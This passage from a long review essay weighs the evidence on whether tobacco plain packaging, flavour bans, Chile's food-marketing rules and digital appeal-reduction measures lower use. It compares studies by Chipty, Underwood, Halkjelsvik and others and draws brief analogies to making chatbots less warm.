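Population studies use national surveys and sales figures to test whether a whole country smokes less once every pack is plain. Experiments with a few hundred smokers cannot show this. Population studies cover far more people and much longer periods, but researchers cannot control who gets a plain pack or what else changes at the same time.

In *Impact of plain packaging of tobacco products on smoking*, experts from Britain, Australasia and North America estimated how much plain packaging alone would reduce adult smoking in its first two years. Their median estimate was a fall of one percentage point, for example from 18% of adults to 17%, and individual estimates ranged from no change to a fall of three points.

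### The Australian government's estimate

Australia's Department of Health hired the economist Tasneem Chipty to estimate the effect of the country's plain packaging law. She had already given evidence for Australia in the trade disputes over the law. Her *Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure* (Chipty, 2016) used a monthly survey by the company Roy Morgan, which asks about 4,500 Australians aged 14 or over whether they smoke. The survey collected 794,750 responses between January 2001 and September 2015.

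Smoking was already in decline, so a simple comparison of before and after would credit the new packs with a fall that was coming anyway. On average, 19.4% of people smoked in the 34 months before the change and 17.2% in the 34 months after it. To find out how much of this 2.2-point fall the packs caused, Chipty used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the influence of each of several factors while holding the others constant. Her model predicted whether a person smoked from:

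- personal details such as age, sex, education, income and work;
- a straight-line trend over the whole period;
- on/off variables for the graphic warnings of 2006 and the tax rises of 2010, 2013 and 2014;
- an on/off variable for the new packs, which switches on in December 2012.

Chipty left out October and November 2012, when shops were selling both kinds of pack. For the last 34 months, her model predicted a smoking rate of 17.21% with the pack variable on and 17.77% with it off. She takes the difference, 0.55 percentage points before rounding, as the estimated effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.095 to 1.01 points. That is about a quarter of the total fall, and her *Addendum to Study of the Impact of the Tobacco Plain Packaging Measure* (2016) converts it into 108,000 fewer smokers. Other start dates for the policy gave similar estimates, between 0.50 and 0.56 points.

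As Chipty notes, the estimate combines the effects of the plain design and the larger health warnings. The pack variable also includes the effects of anything else that changed after December 2012 and is missing from the model.

Chipty thinks her estimate is probably too low, because a trend line can absorb part of a policy's effect. For instance, smoking fell quite fast around the time of the 2006 warnings, yet her model shows no effect of those warnings. She may be right, but the example also shows that it is hard to separate a policy's effect from a trend with this model, so her estimate could also be too high. If the decline sped up after 2012 for some unrelated reason, a straight line through all fifteen years would not capture the change, and the estimated effect of the packs would include it.

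### How little youth smoking changes the total

Even a policy that works well on young people barely shows in national figures at first. Chipty illustrates this with an imaginary policy and roughly realistic numbers for Australia in 2010. There are 3.3 million people aged 14 to 24, and 390,000 of them smoke daily. Each year 1% of the young non-smokers start and 7.6% of the young smokers quit, about 30,000 people in each case, so the number of young smokers stays the same.

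The policy then cuts the rate of starting by a fifth, to 0.8%, and raises the rate of quitting by a fifth, to about 9.2%. In the first year, about 24,000 young people start smoking and 36,000 quit. That leaves 12,000 fewer young smokers than before, which is only 0.07% of a population of 18.1 million.

| Years after the policy | Young smokers without it | Young smokers with it | National prevalence without it | National prevalence with it | Difference in points (unrounded data) |
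|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390,000 | 378,000 | 14.38% | 14.31% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 390,000 | 368,000 | 13.64% | 13.52% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 390,000 | 358,000 | 12.94% | 12.77% | 0.18 |

The effect grows every year and could become large over decades, but a national survey would miss it in the early years. The confidence interval around Chipty's main estimate extends almost half a point in each direction, so even 795,000 responses are too few to distinguish an effect of 0.1 points from none.

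The illustration also makes her main estimate harder to explain. It gives an average fall of about 0.1 points over 34 months, less than a fifth of the 0.55 she found. If the new packs lowered smoking by 0.55 points so soon, most of the effect must have come from adults over 25 who quit or did not relapse. Established smokers hardly changed how much they smoked in the experiments, but those lasted three months at most. Larger warnings may also have caused some of the fall in Australia.

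### One survey, opposite conclusions

Kaul and Wolf had analysed the same Roy Morgan survey in 2014, under contract to Philip Morris, and found no evidence that plain packaging reduced smoking. *Assessing the Sales Impact of Plain Packaging Regulation for Cigarettes* (Bonfrer, Chintagunta and colleagues, 2020) reports that Kaul and Wolf's working paper did not disclose Philip Morris's right to vet its contents. The University of Zurich commissioned a review from Jann, who criticised some of the interpretation but saw no fundamental flaw in the method and did not recommend retraction. *The Short-term Impact of Standardised Packaging on Smoking and Snus Use* (Halkjelsvik, Gasparrini and Vedøy, 2021) reports that an independent reanalysis for the university suggested smoking fell by about half a percentage point among minors, which could have been chance, and found the evidence for adults "considerably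 less convincing".

Diethelm and Farley (2015), in *Refuting tobacco-industry funded research*, reached the opposite conclusion from Kaul and Wolf, finding that smoking fell by 3.7% when plain packs arrived. They reconstructed the monthly figures from the industry-funded reports, according to Greenhalgh and Scollo (2019), in *Real-world research on the effects of plain packaging*, a chapter of a reference work by the charity Cancer Council Victoria. Diethelm works for OxyRomandie, a Swiss anti-tobacco group.

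Much of the disagreement is about the trend in smoking before plain packaging. In a hypothetical example, smoking falls from 20% to 17% over six years, or half a point a year, and a tax rise causes 1.2 points of that fall. Without the tax rise, smoking would have fallen by only 0.3 points a year. In the year plain packs arrive, smoking falls by another half a point. An analyst who ignores the tax rise finds that this fall matches the trend, while one who allows for it finds an extra 0.2 points that the packs might explain. Kaul and Wolf assumed that earlier policies had not affected the trend. Diethelm and Farley allowed for smoke-free laws and the 2010 tax rise, which is more realistic but requires the analyst to choose which earlier policies to include.

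Davidson and Silva (2018) challenged Chipty's report by searching the series for a point where its trend changed. They found none in December 2012. Bonfrer and colleagues think the two results may be compatible, because addicted smokers would respond gradually to any policy.

The analysis by Diethelm and Farley became more prominent because it was the only study of smoking prevalence in the 2017 review by McNeill and colleagues. Cochrane's *Can the use of standardised packaging for tobacco products reduce the use* summarises the review and concludes, with low certainty, that plain packaging "may reduce smoking prevalence". The evidence on consumption was even weaker, and the largest study, of 8,811 Australian smokers, found no change in the number of cigarettes they smoked. In another study, the share of smokers who tried to quit rose from 20.2% to 26.6%, but the review had no data on successful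 quitting or uptake. The review covered only articles from before January 2016, and Cochrane's page still gives the 2017 version, so it does not evaluate the laws that other countries introduced later.

Wayne Hall, an Australian researcher on drug use, is quoted in Science Media Centre's *Australia's plain tobacco packaging didn't reduce number of smokers* as saying that evaluations of the law had come either from its advocates or from researchers funded by the tobacco industry, and that each side had found the result it favoured. Chipty does not clearly belong to either group, though her client had an interest in defending the law. Because the results depend so heavily on the choice of trend, analysts who want a particular answer can easily reach it, even unintentionally.

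### New Zealand as a comparison

A comparison country offers another way to estimate what would have happened without the law. New Zealand resembles Australia in income, culture and most tobacco rules, and it did not introduce plain packs until 2018. Researchers can subtract its change in smoking from Australia's, a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (Australia after − Australia before) − (New Zealand after − New Zealand before)

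If smoking fell from 18% to 16% in Australia and from 19% to 17% in New Zealand, the estimated effect of plain packaging would be zero. This estimate is correct only if smoking would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the law. If a tax rise in New Zealand alone had caused one percentage point of that country's fall, plain packaging would have lowered Australian smoking by one percentage point, but the estimate would still be zero.

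Underwood, Sun and Welters (2020), in *The effectiveness of plain packaging in discouraging tobacco consumption in Australia*, compared Australia with New Zealand using data up to five years after the law. They found no significant effect on prevalence. Relative to New Zealand, Australian households spent less on tobacco, but each smoker consumed more cigarettes. Underwood and colleagues' explanation is that, with packs all alike, smokers chose cheaper brands and could then afford to smoke more. The increase is only relative, since smoking and tobacco consumption both fell in Australia after 2012. It was also significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, according to Buss, Kock and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Standardised Packaging of Tobacco Products Regulations on cigarette consumption*.

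Here too, the larger warnings took effect at the same time as plain packaging. *Does Plain Packaging Regulation Reduce Smoking?*, a post on a trade law blog, reproduces the paper's reply to this problem, which is that the warnings were the same on expensive and cheap brands and so gave smokers no reason to switch between them, whereas the loss of branding did. This is a reasonable defence of the substitution finding, but it doesn't separate the two measures' effects on prevalence.

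The assumption behind the comparison with New Zealand is doubtful. Simon Chapman, a public health professor quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that New Zealand raised tobacco tax by 10% in January of 2011, 2012 and 2013. Australia had no real increase between the end of April 2010 and December 2013. Underwood and colleagues left price out of their model because it moved too closely with the time trend. The New Zealand taxes probably reduced smoking there, which would make Australia's law look less effective and its smokers' consumption look higher. Australia's own yearly increases, which began in December 2013, would have the opposite effect on the later years, so the net error is hard to judge.

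Another of the five experts, Ron Borland, objected that the figures for cigarettes per smoker came from a survey of household spending, which does not record what each person smokes. Borland had advised the government on the law, and a third critic's employer had campaigned for it, but the objections about tax and data hold regardless of who raised them. They make the study poor evidence that the law failed, though they don't show that the law worked.

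Bonfrer and colleagues also used New Zealand for comparison, but they analysed sales recorded at shop tills from January 2011 to December 2013 and included price in their model. They estimate that the packaging law cut Australian sales by 67 million cigarettes a month, or 7.5%. One of them had advised the government on the law's likely effects.

Their estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. Without any, the fall was 26 million cigarettes and not statistically significant. Adjusting for price alone raised it to 95 million, and also adjusting for seasonal differences and the previous month's sales lowered it again. Before the law, sales in the two countries followed slightly different trends, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for price, season and a ban on tobacco displays in New Zealand shops. That makes the comparison more credible,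 though with only about two years of data from before the law, the test could easily miss a real difference.

The fall in sales is hard to reconcile with the survey evidence. Chipty's estimate of a 0.55-point fall in smoking prevalence amounts to about 3% fewer smokers. For sales to fall by 7.5%, the remaining smokers would have had to buy about 4.5% fewer cigarettes each, yet the survey of 8,811 smokers found no change in how many they smoked. Either estimate could be off by enough to account for the gap. The sales data also cover only supermarkets and convenience stores, which sell 72% of Australia's cigarettes, so some of the fall may reflect smokers moving to specialist tobacconists.

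Legal sales would also fall if smokers switched to illegal tobacco, as the industry had predicted they would. Greenhalgh and Scollo report that independent Australian surveys found no increase in illegal tobacco use. Jones, Best and Moodie surveyed British smokers between 2016 and 2022, and their paper, *No Change in Illicit Tobacco Use Following the Introduction of Standardised Packaging?* (2025), likewise describes the industry's claim as unsupported by current evidence.

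### Plain packs with the old warnings

Norway offers a cleaner test because it introduced plain packs in July 2018 without changing its health warnings. Halkjelsvik and colleagues also registered their analysis before the law took effect, so they had less freedom to choose a method for its results. They examined daily smoking and daily use of snus, a smokeless tobacco placed under the lip, in surveys from 2012 to 2019.

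Some of the data came from the national statistics office's random samples, in which more than half of those selected took part. The rest came from a market research survey, in which only 7% to 8% of people who received a text message responded. The table gives the estimated change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Both sources together | Random samples only |
|---|---|---|
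| Daily smoking | −0.47 (−1.12 to +0.18) | −0.10 (−1.09 to +0.90) |
| Women's daily snus use | −0.66 (−1.48 to +0.17) | −0.03 (−1.17 to +1.11) |
| Men's daily snus use | +0.13 (−1.03 to +1.28) | +2.28 (+0.37 to +4.20) |

The combined estimate for smoking is close to Chipty's, but it nearly disappears in the better samples. Halkjelsvik and colleagues call the smoking result inconclusive, and the intervals include both no effect and a fall larger than Australia's. Models in which the effect builds gradually did suggest a faster decline in smoking, but the researchers had not planned these in advance.

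The apparent rise in men's snus use is a reason to be cautious about the method. Plain tins are unlikely to have made snus more popular. Its use had been growing for years, and a trend line that slightly underestimated that growth would produce the same apparent rise.

Canada also kept its old warnings when it introduced plain packs in 2020. Those warnings had covered 75% of the front and back since 2012, according to *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings*. Greenhalgh and Scollo report that the share of Canadian smokers who disliked the look of their pack rose from 29% in 2018 to 45% in 2020, while the warnings became no more effective. In a comparison of Norway and the UK, smokers noticed warnings more and thought more about them only in the UK, which had enlarged its warnings when it made packs plain.

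These findings qualify the laboratory result that plain packs make people look more at the warning. People who had seen the same warnings for years apparently did not notice them more after the logos were removed. A plain background may still make a new warning more noticeable. Smokers in England became more aware of warnings than smokers in six European countries that enlarged the warnings but kept branded packs.

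The plain design thus made packs less attractive even without new warnings. Whether it also reduced smoking by itself is unknown, because the Norwegian result is too imprecise and the Canadian study measured smokers' reactions rather than how many people smoked.

### England's early fall in smoking

In the UK, factories could make only plain packs from May 2016, and shops had until May 2017 to sell their remaining branded packs. Warnings grew to 65% of the main surfaces, and packs of fewer than 20 cigarettes disappeared, which raised the price of the cheapest pack. An evaluation in England therefore measures the combined effect of at least three changes.

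According to Buss and colleagues, Opazo Breton and colleagues found that the odds of smoking in England fell suddenly at the start of the transition to plain packaging. But most of the switch in shops happened between January and April 2017, so the fall came months before most smokers were buying plain packs. Opazo Breton and colleagues suggest that the announcement led people to quit. If so, the packs' loss of appeal did not cause that first drop. Something unrelated to packaging could also have caused it.

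Buss and colleagues looked for effects on how much people smoked. They used monthly interviews with 257,929 adults from 2007 to January 2020 and published their analysis plan in advance. After adjustment for taxes, campaigns and other policies, people who mainly smoked factory-made cigarettes smoked about half a cigarette a day less than expected, with an interval from 1.4 fewer to 0.3 more. Among people who mainly rolled their own, the estimate was almost zero. The larger packs and the possible move to cheaper brands therefore did not lead to much heavier smoking. This makes the increase reported by Underwood and colleagues less likely to be a general result of plain packaging.

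### Young people

National data on whether fewer young people start smoking are limited. Buss and colleagues found that smoking among people aged 16 to 24 fell by about 3%, or 0.8 percentage points, at the start of the English transition. After adjustment, the fall was 1% and could easily have been due to chance. The study had only about 250 participants of this age each month, so it was unlikely to detect a modest change. Its estimate of their smoking rate in May 2016, for example, was 27.7%, with an interval from 22% to 33%. It also measured current smoking, so a fall could reflect fewer people starting or more people quitting.

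Greenhalgh and Scollo describe a government-funded study by French researchers, which found that significantly fewer adolescents started smoking in the year after France introduced plain packs in 2017. The adolescents also became more afraid of the consequences of smoking and less likely to say that friends and family accepted it. This is the most direct evidence on uptake, but France introduced larger, more graphic warnings at the same time. Comparing only two years also cannot separate the effect of either measure from an existing decline.

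In surveys of Australian school students, the share who had never smoked and were certain they would not smoke in the next year was higher in 2013, 2014 and 2017 than in 2011. Greenhalgh and Scollo see the early improvement as a sign that plain packs helped, because tobacco prices did not rise in real terms between 2011 and 2013. The adult figures are less encouraging. A national household survey recorded an unusually large fall in smoking between 2010 and 2013. Smoking did not fall overall in the next three years, although fewer people aged 18 to 24 smoked.

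### Getting used to the packs

An effect that depends on novelty would fade as people forgot the old designs. An English survey that followed the same smokers over time found some sign of this, according to Greenhalgh and Scollo. Smokers thought their cigarettes less appealing and worse value than before the law, both four to six months after the change and two years after it, but fewer thought so at two years. The researchers suggest that smokers had got used to the packs or that new product features had restored some of the appeal.

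In other countries the dislike lasted. In Australia, 70% of smokers disliked the look of their pack in both 2016 and 2018, the latter six years after the law. In *Plain packaging on tobacco products in France*, Pasquereau, Guignard and colleagues (2022) found that the share of smokers who often felt embarrassed to take out their pack because of how it looked rose from 5.9% in 2016 to 11.9% in 2017 and 15.5% in 2018. Smokers aged 18 to 24 were the least likely to feel this way, at 6.9%, which is discouraging for a policy aimed mainly at the young.

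Embarrassed smokers were also more likely to say that the pack made them want to quit (51%, compared with 22% of other smokers). The packs may have caused this difference, but people who already want to quit may find any cigarette pack more embarrassing. Calls to a quitting helpline in New South Wales are a better sign of action, and they rose by 78% when plain packs appeared. The increase peaked after four weeks and lasted about six months, longer than the increase that followed the graphic warnings of 2006.

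In *Impact of standardized tobacco packaging on smoking-related behaviors and perceptions in Singapore*, Ng, Tan and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,873 smokers before plain packs arrived in July 2020 and again a year or more afterwards. The smokers' average rating of their cigarettes' appeal fell from 15.9 to 14.3 out of 25, and 11.7% of them had quit. These changes are hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group. Chipty assumes, for illustration, that about 6% of Australian adult smokers quit each year, and at that rate ordinary quitting would account for much of the Singapore figure. The study also could not count new smokers, because everyone in it already smoked.

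Two of its less welcome findings are also doubtful. The share who had tried to quit in the past year fell from 52.9% to 45.6%, but the second figure excludes the 220 people who had succeeded. If all of them count as having tried, it rises to about 52%. Use of flavoured cigarettes apparently rose from 42% to 60%, but the researchers inferred flavour from the brand people named in the first survey and asked about it directly in the second.

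Opinion surveys show little of the resentment that restrictions can provoke. *Public support for standardised packaging and policy implementation* compares surveys from 2017 and 2023 in 27 European countries. Support rose in the eight that had adopted plain packs and hardly changed in the other 19. Greenhalgh and Scollo report that support also rose among smokers, from 32% to 44% in England between 2016 and 2018, and from 26% to 34% in Canada between 2018 and 2020.

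## Other rules that make products less appealing

Governments have also required warnings on food, banned cartoon characters from cereal boxes, and banned flavours in cigarettes and vapes. The food rules change only how a product looks, as plain packaging does, while flavour bans change what it is like to use, as a ban on warm or flattering chatbots would.

### Tobacco policies compared

Akter, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions to tackle smoking*, reviewed 476 studies of tobacco policies and combined the figures from 265 of them. They did not rank plain packaging, so their results can't show how it compares with, say, a tax rise. They mention it only as a policy that earlier broad reviews also left out.

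The table gives their odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals and the number of studies used for each. A figure above 1 in the first column means that smokers were more likely to quit under the policy, and a figure below 1 in the second means that fewer people smoked. If 10% of smokers would quit without the policy, an odds ratio of 1.8 means that about 17% would quit with it.

| Policy | Quitting | Smoking prevalence |
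|---|---|---|
| Tax or price rises | 1.18 (1.03–1.35), 18 studies | 0.89 (0.80–0.99), 11 studies |
| Smoking bans | 1.05 (0.84–1.31), 8 studies | 0.81 (0.71–0.91), 24 studies |
| Campaigns | 1.17 (1.04–1.33), 20 studies | 0.86 (0.80–0.92), 16 studies |
| Health warnings | 1.86 (1.28–2.69), 6 studies | 0.72 (0.67–0.78), 1 study |
| Flavour bans | 1.81 (0.12–27.89), 2 studies | 1.19 (0.51–2.77), 4 studies |

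Smoking bans, campaigns and taxes have the best evidence for reducing the number of smokers. Taxes make cigarettes more expensive and bans make smoking less convenient, but neither makes the cigarette itself less attractive. Price rises have a fairly predictable effect. Akter and colleagues cite an estimate that a 10% rise cuts tobacco consumption by about 4% in rich countries.

Health warnings showed the largest effect on quitting. But the pattern of results suggested that some studies of warnings and campaigns with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true effects are probably smaller. Most of the 476 studies were also observational, so other causes could explain some of the effects.

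Flavour bans appear to help smokers quit about as much as warnings do, but the estimate comes from only two studies and is compatible with almost any effect. Akter and colleagues also ran a network meta-analysis, which compares policies indirectly as well as directly. It gave nearly the same estimate, 1.80, but with a much narrower interval (1.12 to 2.89), so they report a significant benefit. The extra precision probably comes more from the statistical method than from evidence about flavour bans. The same caution applies to their finding that these bans reduce e-cigarette use, which was significant in the network analysis but not in the direct comparison of three studies.

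Less smoking should mean less disease, but few studies have measured a policy's effect on disease. *Evaluation of Population-Level Tobacco Control Interventions and Health Outcomes* (Akter, Islam and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 144 studies and found a clear link to better health only for smoke-free laws. There was too little research on the other policies to rule out a benefit.

### Plain packs for vapes

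Vapes often come in bright packaging, and researchers have tested plain packs for them, as they have for cigarettes. In *Association of Fully Branded and Standardized e-Cigarette Packaging With Interest in Trying Products* (2023), Taylor, Arnott and colleagues surveyed 2,469 people aged 11 to 18 and 12,046 adults in Great Britain. They randomly assigned each person to see vapes in branded packs or in plain white or green ones. Of the young people who saw green packs, 36% said people their age would have no interest in trying the products, compared with 29% of those who saw branded packs.

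Adults showed no comparable loss of interest. This is a good result for vapes, because regulators want to put off teenagers without discouraging adults who use vapes to stop smoking. But the young people looked at pictures and guessed what others their age would want. Like most of the cigarette pack experiments, the study measured appeal and not use.

### Warnings and cartoon characters in Chile

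Chile introduced a broader law in 2016. It covers packaged food and drink that contain added sugar, salt or saturated fat and exceed set limits for these or for calories. These products must carry black octagonal warnings on the front, and companies may not market them to children or sell them in schools. In July 2018 the government tightened the limits and banned television advertising for them between 6am and 10pm.

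The marketing rules also apply to packages and cover a brand's own mascots, such as Tony the Tiger. In *Prevalence of Child-Directed Marketing on Breakfast Cereal Packages*, Mediano Stoltze, Reyes and colleagues (2019) examined photographs, taken in early 2015 and early 2017, of cereal boxes from Santiago supermarkets. The share with characters, games or other features aimed at children fell from 43% to 15% among regulated cereals but rose from 8% to 30% among cereals below the limits.

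Companies had therefore moved some of the appeal to cereals the law did not restrict. In this case this was probably good, since those cereals contained less sugar or fewer calories. The photographs don't show whether children ate them instead of the restricted ones.

Television advertising changed in a similar way. *The Impact of Mandatory Food-Marketing Regulations on Purchase and Exposure* reports that exposure to advertisements that used cartoon characters and similar appeals to promote regulated products fell by 35% among preschoolers and 52% among adolescents. *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better* found that companies did not move their advertising to the night when the daytime ban began.

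*Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat* (Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues, 2024) tracked the food purchases of 2,844 urban households from July 2013 to June 2019. It compared purchases after the law with those expected if the trend of the three years before it had continued. The table shows the differences, in calories per person per day, for the year after the rules became stricter.

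| Purchases | All calories | Calories from sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Products above the limits | −51.6 (−23.0%) | −30.4 (−36.8%) |
| Other products | +15.1 (+7.1%) | +8.3 (+35.4%) |
| Total | −36.2 (−8.3%) | −21.3 (−20.2%) |

Households made up for roughly 30% of the lost calories with other products. Most of the change came from drinks, where total calories fell by about a quarter, compared with only 4% for food. The effects also lasted, which is encouraging because shoppers might have learned to ignore the warnings. Richer and poorer households responded similarly overall.

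These figures combine the effects of shoppers choosing different products and companies changing their recipes. The recipe changes lower the sugar in a household's shopping even if it buys the same brands. The study also had no comparison country, and some of its results changed when the researchers used a shorter period before the law to estimate the trend. Because the warnings, marketing limits and school ban took effect together, the study can't isolate the effect of removing the cartoon characters.

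The effect on weight is less encouraging. *Institutional gatekeeping of food and beverage marketing in schools and youth sport* reports that regular monitoring of schoolchildren from 2013 to 2019 found no sustained fall in overweight or obesity. Three years may be too short for a difference of 36 calories a day to show up in national figures, and weight also depends on exercise and on food the law doesn't cover.

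### Why flavour bans are closer to removing warmth

A vaper may forget a plain pack after putting it away but will notice a missing flavour at every puff, just as a chatbot user would notice missing warmth in every message. Flavour also makes it easier to start smoking or vaping, because it hides the harshness, and makes the habit more pleasant to continue.

Removing warmth from a chatbot might weaken users' attachment more than a flavour ban weakens nicotine addiction. A vape without flavour still delivers nicotine, whereas warmth may be much of what creates the attachment to a chatbot.

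### What menthol smokers did

Menthol cools the throat and makes smoke easier to inhale. The European Union banned it as a noticeable flavour in cigarettes in May 2020. For *Impact of the European Union's menthol cigarette ban on smoking cessation outcomes*, Kyriakos, Driezen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,326 Dutch smokers shortly before the ban and twice afterwards, the last time in mid-2021. Canada banned menthol nationwide in 2017, and *Smoking prevalence and purchasing of menthol cigarettes since the menthol flavour ban* gives the corresponding figures.

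| What menthol smokers did after the ban | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Quit smoking | 26% | 22% |
| Switched to non-menthol cigarettes | 40% | 59% |
| Said they still smoked menthol | 33% | 20% |

Some menthol smokers would have quit without the bans, since 14% of the Dutch and 15% of the Canadians who already smoked ordinary cigarettes quit over the same periods. The bans may therefore have led about one in ten menthol smokers to quit.

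The Canadian difference of 7.3 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the Dutch one is less certain. Only 99 people in the Dutch sample smoked menthol, and before the ban they were less dependent on nicotine than other smokers and more likely to be planning to quit within six months (46% compared with 30%). After Kyriakos and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the gap in quitting was no longer statistically significant, although menthol smokers were still more likely to have tried to quit.

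The wording of the bans may explain why more Dutch than Canadian smokers kept using menthol. Canada prohibited menthol as an ingredient, whereas the EU prohibited it only where it gives the cigarette a characteristic taste. After researchers checked the brands that Canadian smokers named, they lowered their estimate of the share still smoking menthol from 20% to 11%.

Young people have also responded to flavour bans by changing products. The United States banned flavoured cigarettes other than menthol in 2009. Over the next four years, cigarette use among young people fell by 17%, but their use of cigars, pipes and smokeless tobacco rose by 14%, according to *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban*. Their use of any tobacco fell by only 6%. Canada had a better result after it banned flavoured cigarillos in 2010. Cigarillo use among people aged 15 to 24 fell by 22%,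 with no sign that they smoked more cigarettes instead.

### Fewer vapers, possibly more smokers

Several US states banned most flavoured vapes in 2019 and 2020. In *State-Level Flavored E-Cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates Among Youths and Adults*, Lin, Abdelfattah and colleagues (2026) studied 72,170 survey respondents who had never vaped and checked whether they had started by the next interview. They compared changes in the share who started in four states with bans and 36 without. Among people aged 18 to 24, the share was 10.9% beforehand, and the bans lowered it by an estimated 6 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval of 0.9 to 11.2 points, but this is some of the most direct evidence that removing an appealing feature keeps new users away.

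Lin and colleagues found no clear change among 12- to 17-year-olds, the group that lawmakers most wanted to protect. Shops could not legally sell vapes to them, so many may already have relied on friends or illegal sellers.

Some young adults seem to have turned to cigarettes when states restricted flavored e-cigarettes. Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024), in *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*, used surveys from 2016 to 2023 of 376,963 people aged 18 to 29. In states with restrictions, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points relative to states without them, or at least three more daily smokers for every five fewer daily vapers.

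The rise in smoking could make the policy harmful overall. Friedman and colleagues cite a survey in which experts estimated, on average, that vaping takes away 37% as much healthy life as smoking. By that estimate, a 3.6-point fall in daily vaping prevents as much harm as a fall of about 1.3 points in daily smoking, which is less than the estimated 2.2-point rise. The calculation leaves out any longer-term benefit from young people who never start vaping.

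*State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in six states. In 2022, among people aged 18 to 24, the vaping rate was 6.7 percentage points lower than expected and the smoking rate was 2.7 points higher. Adults over 25 vaped slightly less by 2023, with no clear change in smoking. The extra smoking was mostly among current and former vapers, as would be expected if people were replacing vaping with smoking.

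"More than expected" here means that smoking fell by less, not that it rose. Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell from 6.7% to 3.8% between 2019 and 2023 in states with bans, and from 12.1% to 6.3% in the others. The second fall is twice as large in percentage points, so under this method the difference counts as extra smoking caused by the bans. Proportionally, the two falls are close, at 43% and 48%. If smoking in the states with bans had also fallen by 48%, it would have ended at about 3.5%, 0.3 points below the actual figure.

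Much of the apparent harm may therefore come from comparing states that had few smokers with states that had many. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that smoking may have had little room left to fall in the states with bans. Friedman and colleagues reached similar results after leaving out the ten states with the highest smoking rates, which partly answers this objection. Some substitution is likely, but its size is uncertain.

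The two teams also disagree about Maryland, which exempted menthol and refillable vapes. Friedman and colleagues found that both vaping and smoking fell there, and suggested that a partial ban might avoid pushing people towards cigarettes. Cheng and colleagues found smoking was higher than expected among people aged 18 to 24 there, and concluded that no state had clearly avoided the problem.

Evidence from the Netherlands, which has allowed only tobacco-flavoured vapes since January 2024, is more favourable. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes*, a review of such bans, describes a survey of 1,005 people who had vaped before the change. Nine months later, 22% had quit vaping and about 40% had cut down. Six per cent said the ban had led them to start smoking, but cigarette use across the group fell by 8 percentage points. The survey had no comparison group,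 and 47% of respondents still used banned flavours, often bought abroad.

The same review reports that cigarette sales did not rise in the long term in New York or Rhode Island after those states restricted flavoured vapes. However, sales figures include smokers of every age, so a shift to cigarettes among young people might not be visible in them.

Vape flavours may also help some smokers give up cigarettes, which are more harmful. In a British trial with 886 participants, smokers who used tobacco-flavoured vapes were about half as likely to quit cigarettes as those who used other flavours. But participants' readiness to quit may have affected which flavours they chose, and *The impacts of e‐cigarette flavours*, an overview of systematic reviews, found the evidence on quitting inconclusive. If flavours do help, restricting them to protect new users would also remove something that helps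 existing users quit smoking.

How widely a ban applies also affects what people do. In a 2021 survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 by Tam and colleagues, switching to cigarettes was the second most common response to actual local bans on flavoured vapes. For a hypothetical national ban, the second most common answer was quitting all tobacco. Answers about a hypothetical ban are weaker evidence than reports of actual behaviour, but it makes sense that people quit more readily when substitutes are harder to find.

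### Grey screens

Most phones have a setting that turns the display to shades of grey. It is probably the nearest digital equivalent of a drab pack, because it removes the colour but leaves every app and message the same. In *True Colors*, Holte and Ferraro (2020) studied 161 US college students and found that those who used the setting for just over a week cut their screen time by about 38 minutes a day.

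*Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* (Zimmermann and Sobolev, 2023) compared grey phone screens with time limits that users set themselves, in a randomised experiment with 112 people over several weeks. A control group only monitored their use. The grey screens reduced recorded screen time at once, while the time limits had a smaller effect that appeared gradually.

Neither method led to a measurable improvement in wellbeing or academic performance, although the study did detect a reduction in use. A sample of this size could easily miss a small benefit, and a few weeks may be too short for one to appear. The participants had also agreed to try to use their phones less, whereas people whose phones turned grey because of a law might look for a way to turn the colour back on.

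### Hidden like counts

In 2019 Instagram began hiding the number of likes on other people's posts from some users, hoping to reduce the pressure to compete. Those users could still see the photographs, the comments and the likes on their own posts. Hiding likes resembles a rule on chatbots more closely than a grey screen does, because it removes a social reward.

In May 2021, Instagram made hiding like counts optional rather than hiding them for everyone, saying that some people had found the change beneficial and others annoying. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that hiding the counts had affected people's feelings and use of the app less than the company had expected. The company had a commercial interest in the result and did not publish full data, so this is weaker evidence than the phone experiments. Still, it suggests that removing one visible reward may achieve little when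 the rest of the product stays the same.

### China's limits on playing time

China has tried to reduce heavy gaming among minors by restricting access. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for up to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8pm to 9pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The games remained as attractive as before, so the policy is closer to a smoking ban than to plain packaging.

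Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, tested whether the 2019 rule reduced heavy play, using records of seven billion hours of play from more than two billion accounts. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in a given week after the rule began. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a change this small as unimportant, and concluded that the rule had not reduced heavy play overall. An analysis of the stricter 2021 rule gave a similar result.

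The study's main problem, despite its enormous sample, is that the records did not show players' ages. If minors made up a small share of the accounts, their playing time could have fallen considerably without much effect on the total. Minors could also have used an adult's account. The data covered only some of the games on sale in China, and companies may have enforced the rule more strictly in others. The records also did not cover players' wellbeing, so even a clear fall in hours would not have shown that young people were better off.

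## How companies responded to plain packaging and similar rules

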